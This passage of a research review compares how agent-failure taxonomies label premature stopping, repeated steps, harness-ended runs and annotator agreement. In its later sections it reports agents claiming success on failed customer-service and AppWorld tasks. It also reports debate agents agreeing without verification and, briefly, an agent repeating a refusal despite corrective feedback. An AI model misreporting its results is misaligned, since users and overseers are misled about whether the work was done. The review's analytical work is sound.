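The definitions are hard to apply when a task can't be done. In the AG2 run, the proxy continued after the assistant's explanation that the problem couldn't be solved, and the label was unawareness of termination conditions. If the proxy had accepted the explanation and ended the run, a literal reader could have marked premature termination, because the problem would still have no answer. Neither ending is clearly correct unless someone has decided that a true report of impossibility counts as meeting the objective.

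*How Benchmarks Mis-Score Computer-Use Agents* (2026) puts stopping too early and stopping too late under a single termination code. An annotator using that code wouldn't have to choose between the two, but the resulting count can't show how often each one occurs. The code also doesn't help with a correct stop, which should get no label.

If an agent is allowed to stop by reporting that a task is impossible, the annotator has to check the report. This is fairly easy for a mathematics problem, because the annotator can read the problem and see whether a number is missing. It is harder when the agent uses tools. *Improving Methodologies for Agentic Evaluations Across Domains* shows an agent that calls a "give up" action, saying that the system doesn't respond to its tool calls. The agent stopped too soon if a different command would have worked, but otherwise it was right to give up. The annotator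 may not be able to tell which from the record, since it contains only the commands that the agent tried.

There are three candidates for blame in the "Continue" case:

- **The assistant** reached the right conclusion and reported it. One could fault it for answering each "Continue" instead of finding a form of reply that would end the exchange, if there was one. AgentScope's condition would also point to the assistant, because N_post contains only the assistant's steps.
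- **The proxy** kept the run going after it had received a sufficient explanation. If it was a language model, it failed to recognise that the explanation was a reason to stop. But a proxy can also be a simple script that sends the same reply until it detects an answer in a given format. A script like that isn't "unaware" of anything, and it works exactly as its author wrote it.
- **The designer** decided what would end the conversation. Cemri and colleagues print two prompts for MathChat, the AG2 set-up for mathematics, and only one of them has a rule for unsolvable problems. Without the rule, nobody had told the agents how such a run should end.

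If the run used the prompt without the rule, the designer deserves most of the blame, because a better model would presumably also have noticed the missing data and received the same "Continue". If the prompt included the rule and the assistant ignored it, the assistant would be at fault. If the assistant followed the rule and the proxy still asked it to continue, the stop condition would need fixing.

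MAST places the mode in its system design group, which fits the view that the designer was responsible. But an annotator doesn't have to decide who was responsible, because the label applies to the whole run. The label would be the same if the proxy were a capable model that disregarded clear instructions. A developer who wants to repair the system has to go back to the trajectory to find out whether the design or the model was at fault.

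### One run, two readers

Here is another invented trajectory, in which a single agent reserves a meeting room:

1. The harness gives the agent its task: reserve a room for Tuesday at 10:00, make sure that the reservation is confirmed, and report back.
2. The agent requests room 4, and the booking tool returns "pending".
3. The agent checks the status, and the tool returns "pending".
4. The agent checks the status again, and the tool returns "confirmed".
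5. The agent checks the status once more, and the tool returns "confirmed".
6. The agent reports that room 4 is reserved, and the harness ends the run.

Two careful readers label this run with MAST. They agree that there was no premature termination, since the room is reserved and the report is true, and that the agent wasn't unaware of a termination condition, since it still had to report after line 4 and stopped as soon as it had. Neither reader objects to the check in line 4, because a pending reservation can change and this one did.

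Readers A and B disagree about line 5. Reader A marks it as step repetition because the agent already had its confirmation and nothing since then had put it in doubt. Reader B leaves the label off because the status had changed only a moment earlier, the task required the agent to make sure, and a second check took only one call.

Hou and colleagues' stricter definition doesn't settle this. Both readers can name the repeated step (the status check) and its earlier result ("confirmed" in line 4). They agree that the agent redid a completed step and disagree only about whether doing so was unnecessary.

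AgentScope's condition would probably support Reader A. With k = 1 and each numbered line counted as one step, lines 4 and 5 are neighbouring stretches with the same action and result, so a judge would have little reason to see progress. *LocalLSTC* would support Reader B, because its annotators label only failures left unresolved at the end of a run, and this run succeeded.

The researchers could add a rule that a second successful check is unnecessary if the agent has done nothing since the first. Both readers would then mark line 5, but they would also have to mark an agent that checks twice because the booking tool has given it a false confirmation before.

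## How do other taxonomies classify stopping and repetition?

MAST and AgentScope both have separate categories for stopping too early, repeating steps and failing to stop. Most other schemes divide this behaviour differently, often because they cover a different kind of system or serve a different purpose. Two papers can therefore report very different amounts of "repetition" for agents that behave alike.

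### Premature consensus in debates

In a multi-agent debate, several agents answer the same question, read each other's answers and revise their own. *Understanding Communication Failures in Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (Pitre, Hou and colleagues, 2026) presents a taxonomy of failures in such debates. The agents answered independently in the first round and saw each other's answers in later rounds. A standard debate ended when the agents agreed. If they still disagreed after the last round, usually the fifth, a moderator picked the final answer. Because debates normally ended on agreement, premature agreement was the main way they could stop too early.

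The team ran 7,300 tasks from eight data sets, including medical questions, financial calculations and programming problems. Of these, 3,543 ended with a wrong answer, and the taxonomy covers the 3,211 that went beyond one round. Language models did much of the work that people did for MAST. The researchers fixed six broad groups in advance, then a model summarised each failed debate and proposed three to eight tags for it. Models also sorted the tags into the groups and suggested narrower categories, which the researchers cleaned up by hand.

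To test the taxonomy, three annotators described what had gone wrong in each of 200 failed debates before they saw its labels. About 93% of the errors they described fitted one of the fine-grained labels. When the annotators then applied the labels, their choices had a Jaccard index of 0.73, which is the number of labels they shared divided by the number of different labels they used.

Premature consensus means that the agents converge too early, or follow the majority, without checking independently whether the answer is correct. It occurred in 1,913 of the failed debates, or 59.6%. The category has four subtypes, and one debate can have several:

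- **Social convergence without verification** (1,053 debates): the agents treat agreement itself as evidence.
- **Anchor-driven lock-in** (571): an early answer or a dominant agent fixes the direction of the debate.
- **Premature closure on uncertain or incomplete evidence** (367): the agents stop although evidence or checks are missing.
- **Unresolved conflict masked by agreement** (153): the agents seem to agree but have never settled a real disagreement.

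Only premature closure closely resembles premature termination in MAST, and it occurred in about 11% of the failed debates. In the other subtypes, the agents may have had the information they needed and still settled on a wrong answer. An annotator using MAST would probably mark many of those cases as missing or incorrect verification. The 59.6% figure is therefore a poor estimate of how often agents stop before finishing their work.

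Debates that ended after one round reached the right answer 82% of the time, compared with 46% for longer ones, probably because the questions were easier. Early agreement therefore isn't a fault in itself. The premature consensus label can also apply well before a debate ends. In 16.5% of the debates with that label, the agents went on to ignore a correction.

Pitre and colleagues also found premature consensus in 20% of successful debates, compared with 71% of failed debates on the same mix of data sets. But the model that summarised the failed debates was told that they had failed, while the model that labelled the successful ones wasn't told the outcome. Another part of the study used 304 debates in pairs, one correct and one incorrect on the same question, and didn't tell the labelling model which was which. The model found premature consensus in 134 of them, split nearly evenly between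 correct and incorrect debates. This sample is smaller and the conditions for the label are more explicit, but the comparison is fairer. It suggests that much of the gap between 20% and 71% came from the labelling or from differences between the questions.

The researchers also varied the system's design while keeping the questions the same. Letting agents retrieve evidence made premature consensus less common, but the number of agents, their roles and the use of a supervisor had no detectable effect on it.

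This taxonomy has no category for repeated steps. The closest is "oscillating consensus", in which the group keeps switching between answers (834 debates, or 26%). It also has no category for failing to stop, and largely doesn't need one because the debates have a round limit.

### Failed repairs and unresolved exits

*PrefixGuard* (Huang, Hu and colleagues, 2026) presents a program that warns of failure while an agent is still working. The paper also reviews 500 failed runs, 125 from each of four benchmarks: τ²-Bench (customer service), TerminalBench (command-line work), SkillsBench (varied tasks for agents given "skills") and WebArena (websites). The reviewers, who appear to have been AI agents, had to support each label with quotations and step numbers. The team checked all 1,128 quotations against the trajectories.

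The review used five labels, and a run could get more than one:

| Label | What the reviewer had to find | Runs | Later recovered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unresolved exit | The agent submits, declares completion, gives up or hands over the task with a specific issue unresolved | 160 | 0 |
| Repeated unsuccessful repair | At least two attempts to fix something, then evidence that the problem persists | 119 | 11 |
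| Partial progress | A successful correction, then evidence that another requirement is unmet | 113 | 10 |
| Repeated tool misuse | At least two invalid calls that the tool rejects | 23 | 16 |
| Unincorporated feedback | Explicit corrective feedback, then at least two repetitions of the same behaviour and the same feedback again | 13 | 3 |

At least one of these labels applied to 224 runs, 129 showed only other problems, and the reviewers could not assess the remaining 147. Unresolved exits make up 32% of all 500 runs and 45% of the 353 assessed runs. If every unassessable run had ended in an unresolved exit, the overall rate would be 61%. Most of the uncertainty comes from SkillsBench, where the reviewers could not assess 87 of the 125 runs.

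The results also vary a lot between benchmarks. The reviewers found unresolved exits in 83 of the τ²-Bench runs and only 20 of the TerminalBench runs. The sample has 125 runs from each benchmark, regardless of how many failures each one had, so the overall percentages depend on this sampling choice as well as on how agents behave.

An unresolved exit is narrower than premature termination because the agent has to end its work explicitly, so a run that the harness cuts off doesn't count. It is also broader, because the unresolved issue can be something the agent did wrong as well as something it left out.

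The three labels that involve repetition also differ from MAST's step repetition because they apply only when the repeated action fails or someone objects to it. The repeated search in the museum run would get none of them, because it succeeded. In one of the paper's examples, an agent repeated the same refusal six times, although the feedback each time asked for exactly one executable action. This fits "unincorporated feedback" well but "step repetition" poorly, since a refusal doesn't complete a step that the agent could redo.

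Huang and colleagues have no label for an agent that continues after finishing. They reviewed only failed runs, where such cases are probably rare.

### Labels taken from the end of the run

Some schemes rely on the status that the harness records when a run ends. *LifelongAgentBench* (2025), which tests whether agents learn from one task to the next, describes four common failures: a wrong final answer, a "failure to commit", a format violation and an overflow of the model's context window. In a failure to commit, the agent carries out several operations but never submits an answer, and the harness records that it reached the task limit. The agent may have finished the work without recognising that it should stop, or it may have repeated steps without making progress. MAST would label these two cases differently, but here both get the same status.

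*UniACE* (2026) has six categories. Three concern the agent's decisions (unparseable output, invalid tool calls and faulty reasoning), and three concern execution (a timeout, too many iterations and context overflow). A language model reads the trajectory, the error message and the grader's reasoning, and can assign more than one category. The execution labels come mainly from signals that the harness records, so they should reliably identify what ended the run, but they don't explain why the agent was still working. Stopping too early has no separate category and would probably be classified as faulty reasoning.

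*Benchmarking and Error Analysis of Deep Search and Deep Research LLM Agents* (2026) similarly separates system-level errors from task-level errors, to avoid attributing infrastructure faults to an agent's reasoning. It finds system-level errors mainly with parsing rules and uses a language model, guided by people, to judge task-level errors.

*TRAIL* (2025) puts both kinds of error into one taxonomy and criticises MAST for covering only reasoning and coordination. Its annotators label individual spans, which are recorded operations such as a model call or a tool call. According to *Holistic Evaluation and Failure Diagnosis of AI Agents* (2026), the collection has 841 errors in 148 trajectories, or 5.7 per trajectory, in more than 20 categories, including resource exhaustion. Annotators also rate each error's impact as low, medium or high, so they can record a harmless repeat without giving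 it the same weight as a loop that used up the budget. MAST doesn't allow this distinction because it only marks errors as present or absent.

### Schemes that look for one decisive failure

*AgentRx* (2026) is a method for finding the critical step in a failed run and assigning it a category. A language model judge answers a few yes/no questions about the step before choosing a label. The first category, "Instruction/Plan Adherence Failure", covers an agent that had the right goal and enough information but departed from the plan. It includes both missed steps and unnecessary ones, such as extra tool calls. In the museum run, leaving out museum C and searching twice for museum A would both belong here. The combined category is useful for checking whether an agent follows its plan, but its count doesn't separate agents that do too little from those that do too much.

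*Aegis* (2025) treats the first unsuccessful subtask in a run as the failure. It analysed 142 failed runs this way, ignoring errors that the agent corrected without affecting the outcome. This method avoids counting the consequences of an early mistake as separate failures. It also leaves out most harmless repetition, because an agent that redoes a subtask successfully hasn't failed at it.

AgentErrorBench (Zhu et al., 2025) has no main category for stopping. Pitre and colleagues list its categories as planning, tool use, memory, reflection, action and system-level failures.

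### Faults in the software behind the agents

Shah, Morovati and colleagues (2026), in *Characterizing Faults in Agentic AI*, studied bug reports and code changes instead of trajectories. They collected 13,602 of these from 40 GitHub projects and analysed a sample of 385 by hand. Their taxonomy has 34 types of fault in 14 categories, and they also labelled each case with a symptom and a root cause.

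Termination problems fall mainly under "Agent Lifecycle and State", which has 38 faults, about a tenth of the sample. This category includes defective termination logic and errors in scheduling, delegation and the agent's stored state. According to the paper, such faults can make an agent skip tasks, repeat actions or enter an uncontrolled loop, three behaviours that MAST classifies separately.

The software that runs an agent can also repeat steps the model didn't call for. In the Langflow project, a wrong configuration made the whole pipeline run several times, which duplicated tool calls. In Agno, another project, tools ran more than once because the framework mishandled a model provider's streamed output. Shah and colleagues place the Agno case under "LLM Interaction Faults", so their 38 lifecycle faults don't include every case of repetition. An annotator reading either trajectory might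 mark it as step repetition and blame the model.

These records give better evidence about causes than a trajectory usually does, because the developers often had to find the defect to fix it. But they cover only problems that someone reported and resolved in the project. If the model itself ends a task too soon, there may be no line of code to correct and no bug report. The tenth is a share of reported software faults, so it is weak evidence of how often agents fail to stop properly.

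Shah and colleagues then asked 145 developers to rate how relevant each fault type was in practice, from 1 to 5. The average rating was 3.97, and 122 developers said the taxonomy broadly matched their experience. This supports the categories, but developers can find a fault highly relevant even if it is rare.

In written comments, several developers described agents that continued after reaching their goal, checked for updates excessively or made runaway calls to outside services. One reported agents that kept calling these services after solving the task, until they hit a rate limit. Shah and colleagues conclude that their taxonomy may need a clearer category for resources wasted by an agent's behaviour. That category would include much of what MAST calls unawareness of termination conditions. The developers, who had worked with agents, had therefore independently raised a problem that the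 MAST annotators found in trajectories.

### The schemes side by side

In this table, a dash means that the scheme has no category of its own for the behaviour.

| Scheme | Stops too early | Repeats | Does not stop | Ended from outside | Labels allowed | What gets the label |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MAST | Premature termination | Step repetition | Unaware of termination conditions | – | Several | Run |
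| AgentScope, by Bi and colleagues | Premature termination | Step loop | Termination miss | – | Several candidates, then one | Step |
| Debate taxonomy, by Pitre and colleagues | Premature consensus | Oscillating consensus (closest) | – | – | Several | Run, with supporting evidence |
| Review of failed runs, by Huang and colleagues | Unresolved exit | Repeated unsuccessful repair, repeated tool misuse, unincorporated feedback | – | – | Several | Episode within a run |
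| *UniACE* | – | – | Iteration limit (closest) | Timeout, iteration limit, context overflow | Several | Run |
| *LifelongAgentBench* | – | – | Failure to commit | Task limit, context overflow | One | Run |
| Software faults, by Shah and colleagues | Agent lifecycle and state | Agent lifecycle and state, sometimes LLM interaction | Agent lifecycle and state | Failure handling, among others | One fault type, symptom and root cause | Bug report or code change |

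The labels for the museum run depend heavily on the scheme. An annotator using MAST would mark both premature termination and step repetition, and only these labels would show that the agents had repeated a search. Huang and colleagues' reviewers would mark only an unresolved exit. *LifelongAgentBench* would record a wrong final answer, and *UniACE* would probably record faulty reasoning, because nothing unusual happened in the harness.

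### How the rules change the counts

A scheme that allows only one label per run will usually record less repetition than one that allows several. In 78 of Huang and colleagues' runs, the reviewers found repeated unsuccessful repair, partial progress and an unresolved exit together. Typically, the agent in these runs fixed one thing, tried repeatedly to fix another and then gave up. If the reviewers had been allowed one label and had always chosen the exit in these runs, the count for repeated repair would have fallen from 119 to at most 41. Choosing the repair instead would have cut the count for unresolved exits from 160 to at most 82.

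The label also depends on the rule for choosing it. AgentScope first collects candidate failures and then selects the one that best explains the bad outcome, so it should rarely select a harmless repeat. Bi and colleagues compared these selections with those in Who&When, a collection of failed runs whose annotators generally marked the first mistake. When AgentScope ran on GPT-5.1, many of the selections they examined were later steps in the same chain of errors, where an agent checked its work, submitted an answer or stopped. Choosing the decisive error will therefore tend to place the label on endings more often than choosing the first error.

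Counting every occurrence of a failure, instead of every affected run, raises the totals for failures that recur within a run. Pitre and colleagues report that their models assigned the premature consensus label 2,272 times across 1,913 debates. Premature consensus accounts for 15% of the 15,087 labels assigned across all categories, but it occurs in 59.6% of the failed debates.

Broad or merged categories can hide a failure completely, as they do with missed and unnecessary steps in *AgentRx*. Published results can hide failures in the same way. *Harbor Adapters and Harbor-Index* (Shi, Lin and colleagues, 2026) groups the failure modes on which its annotators agreed least under "Others" in its main chart.

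Many researchers label only failed runs. *Failure as a Process* (2026) does this for coding agents on Terminal-Bench, where a run passes if the final state of the system satisfies the tests. An agent can therefore repeat a command twenty times and still pass, and none of those repeats will be in the annotated data.

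## Which endings do behaviour labels miss?

Labels such as premature termination and step repetition describe what agents do. But some runs end because of something outside the agents, such as a refused call to the model. Others end with an agent reporting success on a task it has failed. Both kinds of run can look like ordinary wrong answers in a data set.

### Answers that no agent wrote

Wang and colleagues found an example in Who&When, the public collection of 184 failed multi-agent runs. The 58 runs in its "hand-crafted" part came from Magentic-One, whose orchestrator directs a web surfer, a file surfer, a coder and a terminal agent. The other 126 came from automatically assembled teams of AG2 agents. The researchers repeatedly saw Magentic-One runs end the same way. The model provider's content filter refused a call from the orchestrator, and the experiment script then printed a final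 answer that no agent had produced.

A search of the raw text of all 184 runs found this crash in 26 of the 58 Magentic-One runs (45%) and none of the 126 AG2 runs. In 25 of those 26, the script had supplied an answer. The counts should be reliable because a text search needs no judgement, but they come from one experiment. Since Who&When contains only failed runs, they don't show how often content filters stop Magentic-One in general.

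Who&When's annotators had named the agent responsible for each failure. For the 25 runs with a substitute answer, they blamed the orchestrator in 4 and another agent in 21, usually the web surfer. This is probably how a crash turns into a "wrong answer by the web surfer":

1. The orchestrator sends the web surfer to look something up.
2. The web surfer opens several pages without finding it, and its reports go into the conversation.
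3. The orchestrator calls the model to update its "progress ledger". This is a short set of questions, such as whether the team has satisfied the request, whether it is looping and which agent should act next.
4. The content filter rejects the call with an error (HTTP 400). Without the ledger, the orchestrator can't choose a next step, and the loop ends.
5. The experiment script prints a final answer anyway.
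6. The grader marks the answer wrong, and the run enters the collection as a failure.
7. An annotator has to name one agent and one decisive step. The script and the provider aren't agents, so the web surfer's fruitless browsing is the most visible problem left.
8. When other researchers test a method for finding the responsible agent, the method scores a point on this run if it names the web surfer.

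The web surfer may still have made a real mistake. Wang and colleagues had a language model read 29 of the Magentic-One runs in full, about 16 of which ended with a substitute answer. The model was told to record the earliest fault that led to each failure, and it never assigned that fault the researchers' code for the crash. So the agents had apparently gone wrong before the filter stopped them. The record doesn't show whether they would have recovered.

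The problem is larger for tests of diagnostic methods, because in 25 of 58 runs (43%) the answer under investigation came from a script. Wang and colleagues recommend marking such runs and reporting them separately from agent errors.

### Endings that the harness records

A harness can record a crash, a limit or an unreadable output without anyone judging the agent's behaviour. Liu, Yu and colleagues (2023), in *AgentBench*, did this in an early test of 27 language models in eight environments. Every run got one of five finish statuses:

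- **Complete:** the task ends normally.
- **Context limit exceeded:** the history is too long for the model.
- **Invalid format:** the agent doesn't follow the required format.
- **Invalid action:** the format is right, but the environment doesn't allow the action.
- **Task limit exceeded:** the agent reaches the maximum number of turns, or repeats its output for many turns.

The statuses were distributed very differently across environments. Here are three that all measure success as the percentage of tasks solved:

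| Finish status | Operating system | Database | Household |
|---|---|---|---|
| Complete | 75.0% | 37.9% | 13.1% |
| Context limit exceeded | 0.1% | 0.7% | 0.7% |
| Invalid format | 0.0% | 53.3% | 0.0% |
| Invalid action | 0.9% | 0.0% | 64.1% |
| Task limit exceeded | 23.9% | 8.0% | 22.1% |
| *Average success rate* | *10.8%* | *13.0%* | *13.0%* |

Depending on the environment, "Complete" can mean that the agent succeeded or only that it gave an answer. In the operating system tasks, three quarters of the runs ended normally, but only about one in nine succeeded. In the household tasks, the two figures are almost equal, probably because the environment ended a run normally when the agent reached the goal.

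"Task limit exceeded" is also imprecise because it combines agents that ran out of turns with agents that repeated themselves. In a puzzle game where the agent asks yes-or-no questions, 82.5% of runs had this status, but the status doesn't show how many agents were still asking useful questions.

The models in *AgentBench* are long out of date, but newer benchmarks use similar codes. *V-ICAL Bench* (2026), which tests how well agents learn from videos, tracks timeouts, invalid actions, token overflow and "early termination". Here, "early termination" means that the agent failed or died inside the environment before reaching the goal, so it has little to do with premature termination in MAST.

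How often a run ends with invalid output depends partly on how many retries the harness allows. *AgentBench* allowed none in its database tasks, which helps to explain the 53.3%. *WorldBench* gives the agent one retry with a reminder of the format, and *V-ICAL Bench* records an invalid action only after three unusable responses. A model that gets the format wrong once and then corrects itself would fail under the first rule but continue under the other two.

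*Contain, Conform, Compare (Extended Version)* (2026), an evaluation kit for small coding agents, has more detailed codes:

- solved
- unsolved, run completed
- tool-call budget reached
- unsolved at the five-minute limit
- no submission
- unsolved, over-long prompt rejected
- interrupted job

The kit classifies interrupted jobs under infrastructure, excludes them from the analysis and reruns them. Jobs with any of the other six codes count as agent runs.

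These codes combine how the run ended with whether the agent solved the task. Suppose an agent fixes the bug in two minutes and then keeps making harmless edits until the five-minute limit. The run would presumably be coded "solved", because the time-limit code covers only unsolved runs. This could well be a case of unawareness of termination conditions, but the code would not show that. To find such runs, a researcher would have to use the separate columns for running time and tool calls.

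*UniACE* again relies on judgement, because a language model assigns its codes. Under its prompt, the model should choose "context overflow" for errors about token limits, and one of the examples is a rate limit due to tokens. A rate limit usually means the user has sent the provider too much text in a short time, which can happen even when each call fits in the context window. The prompt also groups useless loops with false claims of success under "reasoning deficit". A harness that recorded the original error directly could avoid at least the confusion between rate limits and context overflow.

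### Whether to count infrastructure failures

Many benchmarks exclude infrastructure failures from an agent's score. *SpecPath* (2026), a test of coding agents, uses a fixed sequence of decisions to determine which failures to exclude. A timeout, an empty patch or a failed test counts against the agent, but a missing response from the model's provider doesn't. Agents have 20 minutes, and the researchers acknowledge that a timeout can turn a nearly complete patch into a failure.

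Vasudevan and colleagues have a similar rule for their patient-care cases. A language model translates each of the agent's requests into operations that the simulation can run. If this translator can't parse a request or settle a disagreement about its meaning, the researchers record an infrastructure failure and run the case again.

Rerunning is reasonable if the fault has nothing to do with the agent, but a content filter reacts to the text of a call, which depends on the task, on what the agents have written and possibly on the pages they have opened. If researchers discard every blocked run, they may remove certain kinds of task more often than others. If they rerun until nothing is blocked, the system will look more dependable than it is in use. Publishing the number of excluded runs, with the reason for each, would largely solve this.

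### False success and honest failure

Even when an agent ends a run itself, it can misreport the result. In *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure*, Advani (2026) uses "false success" for cases where an agent claims to have completed a task but the state of the environment shows otherwise. In an "honest failure", the agent admits that it can't complete the task or hands it over to a person.

Advani studied 9,876 customer-service runs of eight models on τ²-Bench. An automatic check of the final state had already marked 1,730 of them as failures. To find out what the agents had claimed, Advani searched each failed run's closing message for two lists of phrases:

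- **Claims of completion**, such as "successfully", "all set", "has been", or "refund" followed by an amount.
- **Signs of failure or handover**, such as "I cannot", "unable to process", "shall I proceed" or a transfer to a human agent.

A message that matched only the first list counted as a false success, and one that matched only the second counted as an honest failure. Messages that matched both or neither were ambiguous. This gave 616 false successes, 753 honest failures and 361 ambiguous endings.

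The method is fast and reproducible, but some of its labels are odd. The words "has been" are enough to count as a claim of completion, so "Your refund request has been denied" would be labelled a false success. "Shall I proceed?" counts as an honest failure, although the agent admits no failure and is only waiting for an answer. An annotator using MAST might label that ending premature termination.

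To validate the labels, Advani drew 100 false successes and 100 honest failures, and a human annotator classified them without first seeing the automatic label. The annotator and the automatic labels agreed on 91.5% of cases, with a reported kappa of 0.86, though the published counts give a figure closer to 0.84. GPT-5, using the same definitions, agreed with the annotator on 83.5%, a kappa of 0.71. On this narrow question, simple phrase matching agreed with the human more often than GPT-5 did.

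The sample left out ambiguous endings, which make up a fifth of all failures, so the kappa describes only the easier cases. Even so, the human considered 11 of the 200 endings ambiguous, and these account for most of the 17 disagreements. Vasudevan and colleagues kept unclear cases when their reviewers labelled the closing summaries in *BABA-Bench*, and two people working independently reached a kappa of only 0.48. About a third of those summaries mixed finished and unfinished work, which these two labels don't describe well. For example, an agent might report that it has ordered a walker but that the insurer still has to approve it.

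### How common false success is

On τ²-Bench, the results varied greatly by domain:

| Domain | Runs | Failed runs | False success | Honest failure | Ambiguous |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Airline | 1,797 | 393 | 45% | 38% | 17% |
| Retail | 4,029 | 895 | 47% | 28% | 24% |
| Telecom | 4,050 | 442 | 3% | 79% | 18% |

The last three columns are percentages of failed runs. False success makes up about 10% of all runs in airline and retail and 0.4% in telecom.

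In the telecom tasks, unlike in the others, the simulated customer can also act and check the result. An agent may be less likely to claim to have fixed a phone if the customer can check it and say it still doesn't work. Advani treats this as a hypothesis because telecom is the only such domain, it has just 15 false successes, and its tasks differ from the others in other ways.

The share of failures that were false successes also varied widely between models. It was 13% for GPT-5.2, 30–35% for two Claude models, roughly 40–50% for the Gemini models and GLM-5, and 79% for Qwen3-Max-Thinking. Qwen's false successes often included written reasoning that the requested action should have worked, with no check of whether it had. These are shares of each model's failures, so a model that rarely fails can have a high percentage and still mislead few users.

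Advani repeated the study on AppWorld, where the agent writes "success" or "fail" to a database when it finishes. This makes the claim explicit and removes the need for phrase matching. Two of the four agent designs wrote "success" every time they finished, whatever the result, so Advani excluded them. In the other two, 1,425 (75.8%) of the 1,879 failed runs with a status were false successes. The agents used older models, such as GPT-4o and LLaMA-3.

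The 75.8% depends heavily on leaving out runs with no status. Advani says the agent stopped mid-task in these runs without giving any signal. The two remaining designs had 1,042 of them. If all of these failed, which seems likely, false success would make up only 49% of failures. A researcher studying termination would also most want to know what happened in the excluded runs, because the missing status doesn't show whether the agent gave up, crashed or reached a limit.

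False success and premature termination overlap, but either can occur without the other. An agent can carry out every step, get one wrong and then claim success, which is a false success with no missing work. It can also give up much too early and say so, which is a premature termination but an honest failure. MAST has no label for whether the agent admitted that the work was unfinished. That admission matters because a customer waiting for a refund can try again if they know the agent failed.

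### What a record of an ending should contain

A useful record would keep four facts separate: who ended the run, on what signal, what was claimed, and whether the goal was met. Here they are for the museum run and four other endings:

| Run | Who ended it | Signal | Claim | Goal met? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Museum run | The planner | Declaration of completion | Complete | No |
| Blocked Magentic-One run | The model's provider | Content-filter error | None from an agent; the script printed an answer | No |
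| AppWorld false success | The agent | Status "success" | Complete | No |
| AppWorld honest failure | The agent | Status "fail" | Not complete | No |
| Coding agent that fixes the bug and keeps editing | The harness | Five-minute limit | None | Yes |

A grader that looked only at the goal would give the first four runs the same result.

The harness should record who ended the run, on what signal, and who wrote the final answer. This last detail matters because Wang and colleagues could identify the substitute answers only by going back to the raw logs. The agent's claim about whether it finished is easy to record if the agent has to fill in a status field, but the field must allow for partly finished work.

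Annotators may need to record the signal to stop separately from how the agent finally stops. In *BABA-Bench*, an agent that has used all 150 actions can still call "finish" once. A record of only the last event would make it look as if the agent chose to stop, when it had run out of actions.

"Goal met" also needs careful interpretation, because stopping without success is sometimes the right decision. Wang and colleagues distinguish task completion, where the final state satisfies the goal, from safe termination, where the agent declines or hands over the task in a way the specification allows. If an airline's rules forbid a refund, an agent that explains this and transfers the customer may have acted correctly. The record could have a third value for such cases, such as "permitted stop".

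With these facts, an annotator can quickly rule out some labels. The agent in the blocked Magentic-One run didn't decide to stop too soon, and the coding agent that kept editing is a candidate for unawareness of termination conditions. To confirm that label, the annotator would need to know when the agent first met the goal. A test at the end of the run can't show this, so the harness would have to run the test after every step or save enough intermediate states to run it later.

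## How far do human annotators agree?

Cemri and colleagues report that people using MAST reached a kappa of 0.88, which is strong agreement on McHugh's scale. That figure comes from ten trajectories and covers all the failure modes together, so it is weak evidence that two people would agree on a case of premature termination, or on a borderline repeat like the extra status check in the meeting-room run.

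### The MAST agreement rounds

Three annotators labelled five trajectories in each of three rounds. The team later added a round on OpenManus and Magentic-One, two systems it hadn't used to build the list. Cohen's kappa compares two people at a time, so the figures are averages over the annotators.

| Round | Trajectories | Kappa |
|---|---|---|
| 1, with the first list | 5 | 0.24 |
| 2, after revising the list | 5 new ones | 0.92 |
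| 3 | 5 new ones | 0.84 |
| Later round on the two added systems | Probably 4 to 6 | 0.79 |

The agreement score of 0.88 is the mean of rounds two and three. The introduction to the first version of the paper reports it for all 15 trajectories, but five of those were from round one, where agreement was 0.24.

Cemri and colleagues estimate that reaching this level of agreement took about ten hours of discussion to settle disagreements, not counting labelling time. That is 40 minutes per trajectory over the first three rounds.

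The paper reports 21 human-labelled trajectories, but the released file has 19. Subtracting the first fifteen suggests that the later round had either six or four.

It is also unclear which list of failure modes the annotators used. According to the paper, rounds two and three used the same finished taxonomy, but in the released file only the last of the four rounds used the final 14 modes. If the file's four rounds are the four in the table, in the same order, the 0.92 and 0.84 come from an earlier list of 17 modes, and only the 0.79 comes from the final one.

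### What 70 decisions can support

Five trajectories and fourteen modes make 70 yes/no decisions for each pair of annotators, and most of the answers are "absent". Suppose each annotator marks 15 modes as present, or three per run, which is close to the average of 2.9 that Wang and colleagues found in failed runs. If the two share 14 of these marks, they disagree on two decisions out of 70:

p_o = 68/70 = 0.9714

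p_e = (15/70)² + (55/70)² = 0.6633

kappa = (0.9714 − 0.6633) / (1 − 0.6633) ≈ 0.92

If two more decisions change, kappa falls to 0.83. The whole difference between rounds two and three could therefore be two decisions per pair. The effect is larger when failures are rarer, as the last column shows:

| Disagreements out of 70 | Percent agreement | Kappa, 15 marks each | Kappa, 5 marks each |
|---|---|---|---|
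| 0 | 100% | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 2 | 97% | 0.92 | 0.78 |
| 4 | 94% | 0.83 | 0.57 |
| 6 | 91% | 0.75 | 0.35 |

For one pair of annotators with a kappa of 0.83, the usual approximation gives a 95% confidence interval from about 0.67 to 0.99. Three annotators provide somewhat more information than one pair, but the approximation assumes independent decisions, and two people who read an episode differently may disagree on several modes at once.

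The improvement after round one is much too large to be an accident of this kind. If each annotator made 15 marks, a kappa of 0.24 corresponds to about 18 disagreements, with only six marks in common. The revision and the discussions clearly helped. The differences between 0.92, 0.84 and 0.79 are small enough to ignore.

### Agreement on a single mode

Overall kappa can be high even when annotators completely disagree about which runs show a particular failure mode. Suppose the two disagreements in the calculation above both concern premature termination, which one annotator marks only in the first run and the other only in the second. Overall kappa is still 0.92. On premature termination alone, the annotators agree on three of five decisions (0.60), which is below the 0.68 expected by chance, so kappa is −0.25.

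Five decisions are too few for a useful kappa. If one annotator marks a single run and the other marks that run and one more, kappa is 0.55, even though they disagree on only one run. If neither marks any run, kappa is undefined because the formula divides zero by zero.

Some failure modes may never have come up in the agreement rounds. Disobeying a role specification makes up 1.5% of the labels in MAST-Data, so ten runs with three labels each would contain fewer than 0.5 such labels on average. If it was absent from all ten, the annotators' agreement that it was absent didn't test its definition. The same ten runs would contain about five labels for step repetition (15.7% of labels) and four for unawareness of termination conditions (12.4%). These estimates are rough because MAST-Data and the agreement rounds cover different mixes of systems.

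The released human labels include each annotator's mark for each mode, so a kappa can be calculated for each termination category, but it would be unreliable. Only one round used the final list, and it had about five trajectories. Pooling all 19 would mix several versions of the definitions and include round one, when the annotators hardly agreed. Even with a single list, 19 runs are too few for a precise estimate. If two annotators each marked step repetition in five runs and disagreed on two runs, kappa would be 0.73, with a 95% interval from about 0.37 to 1.

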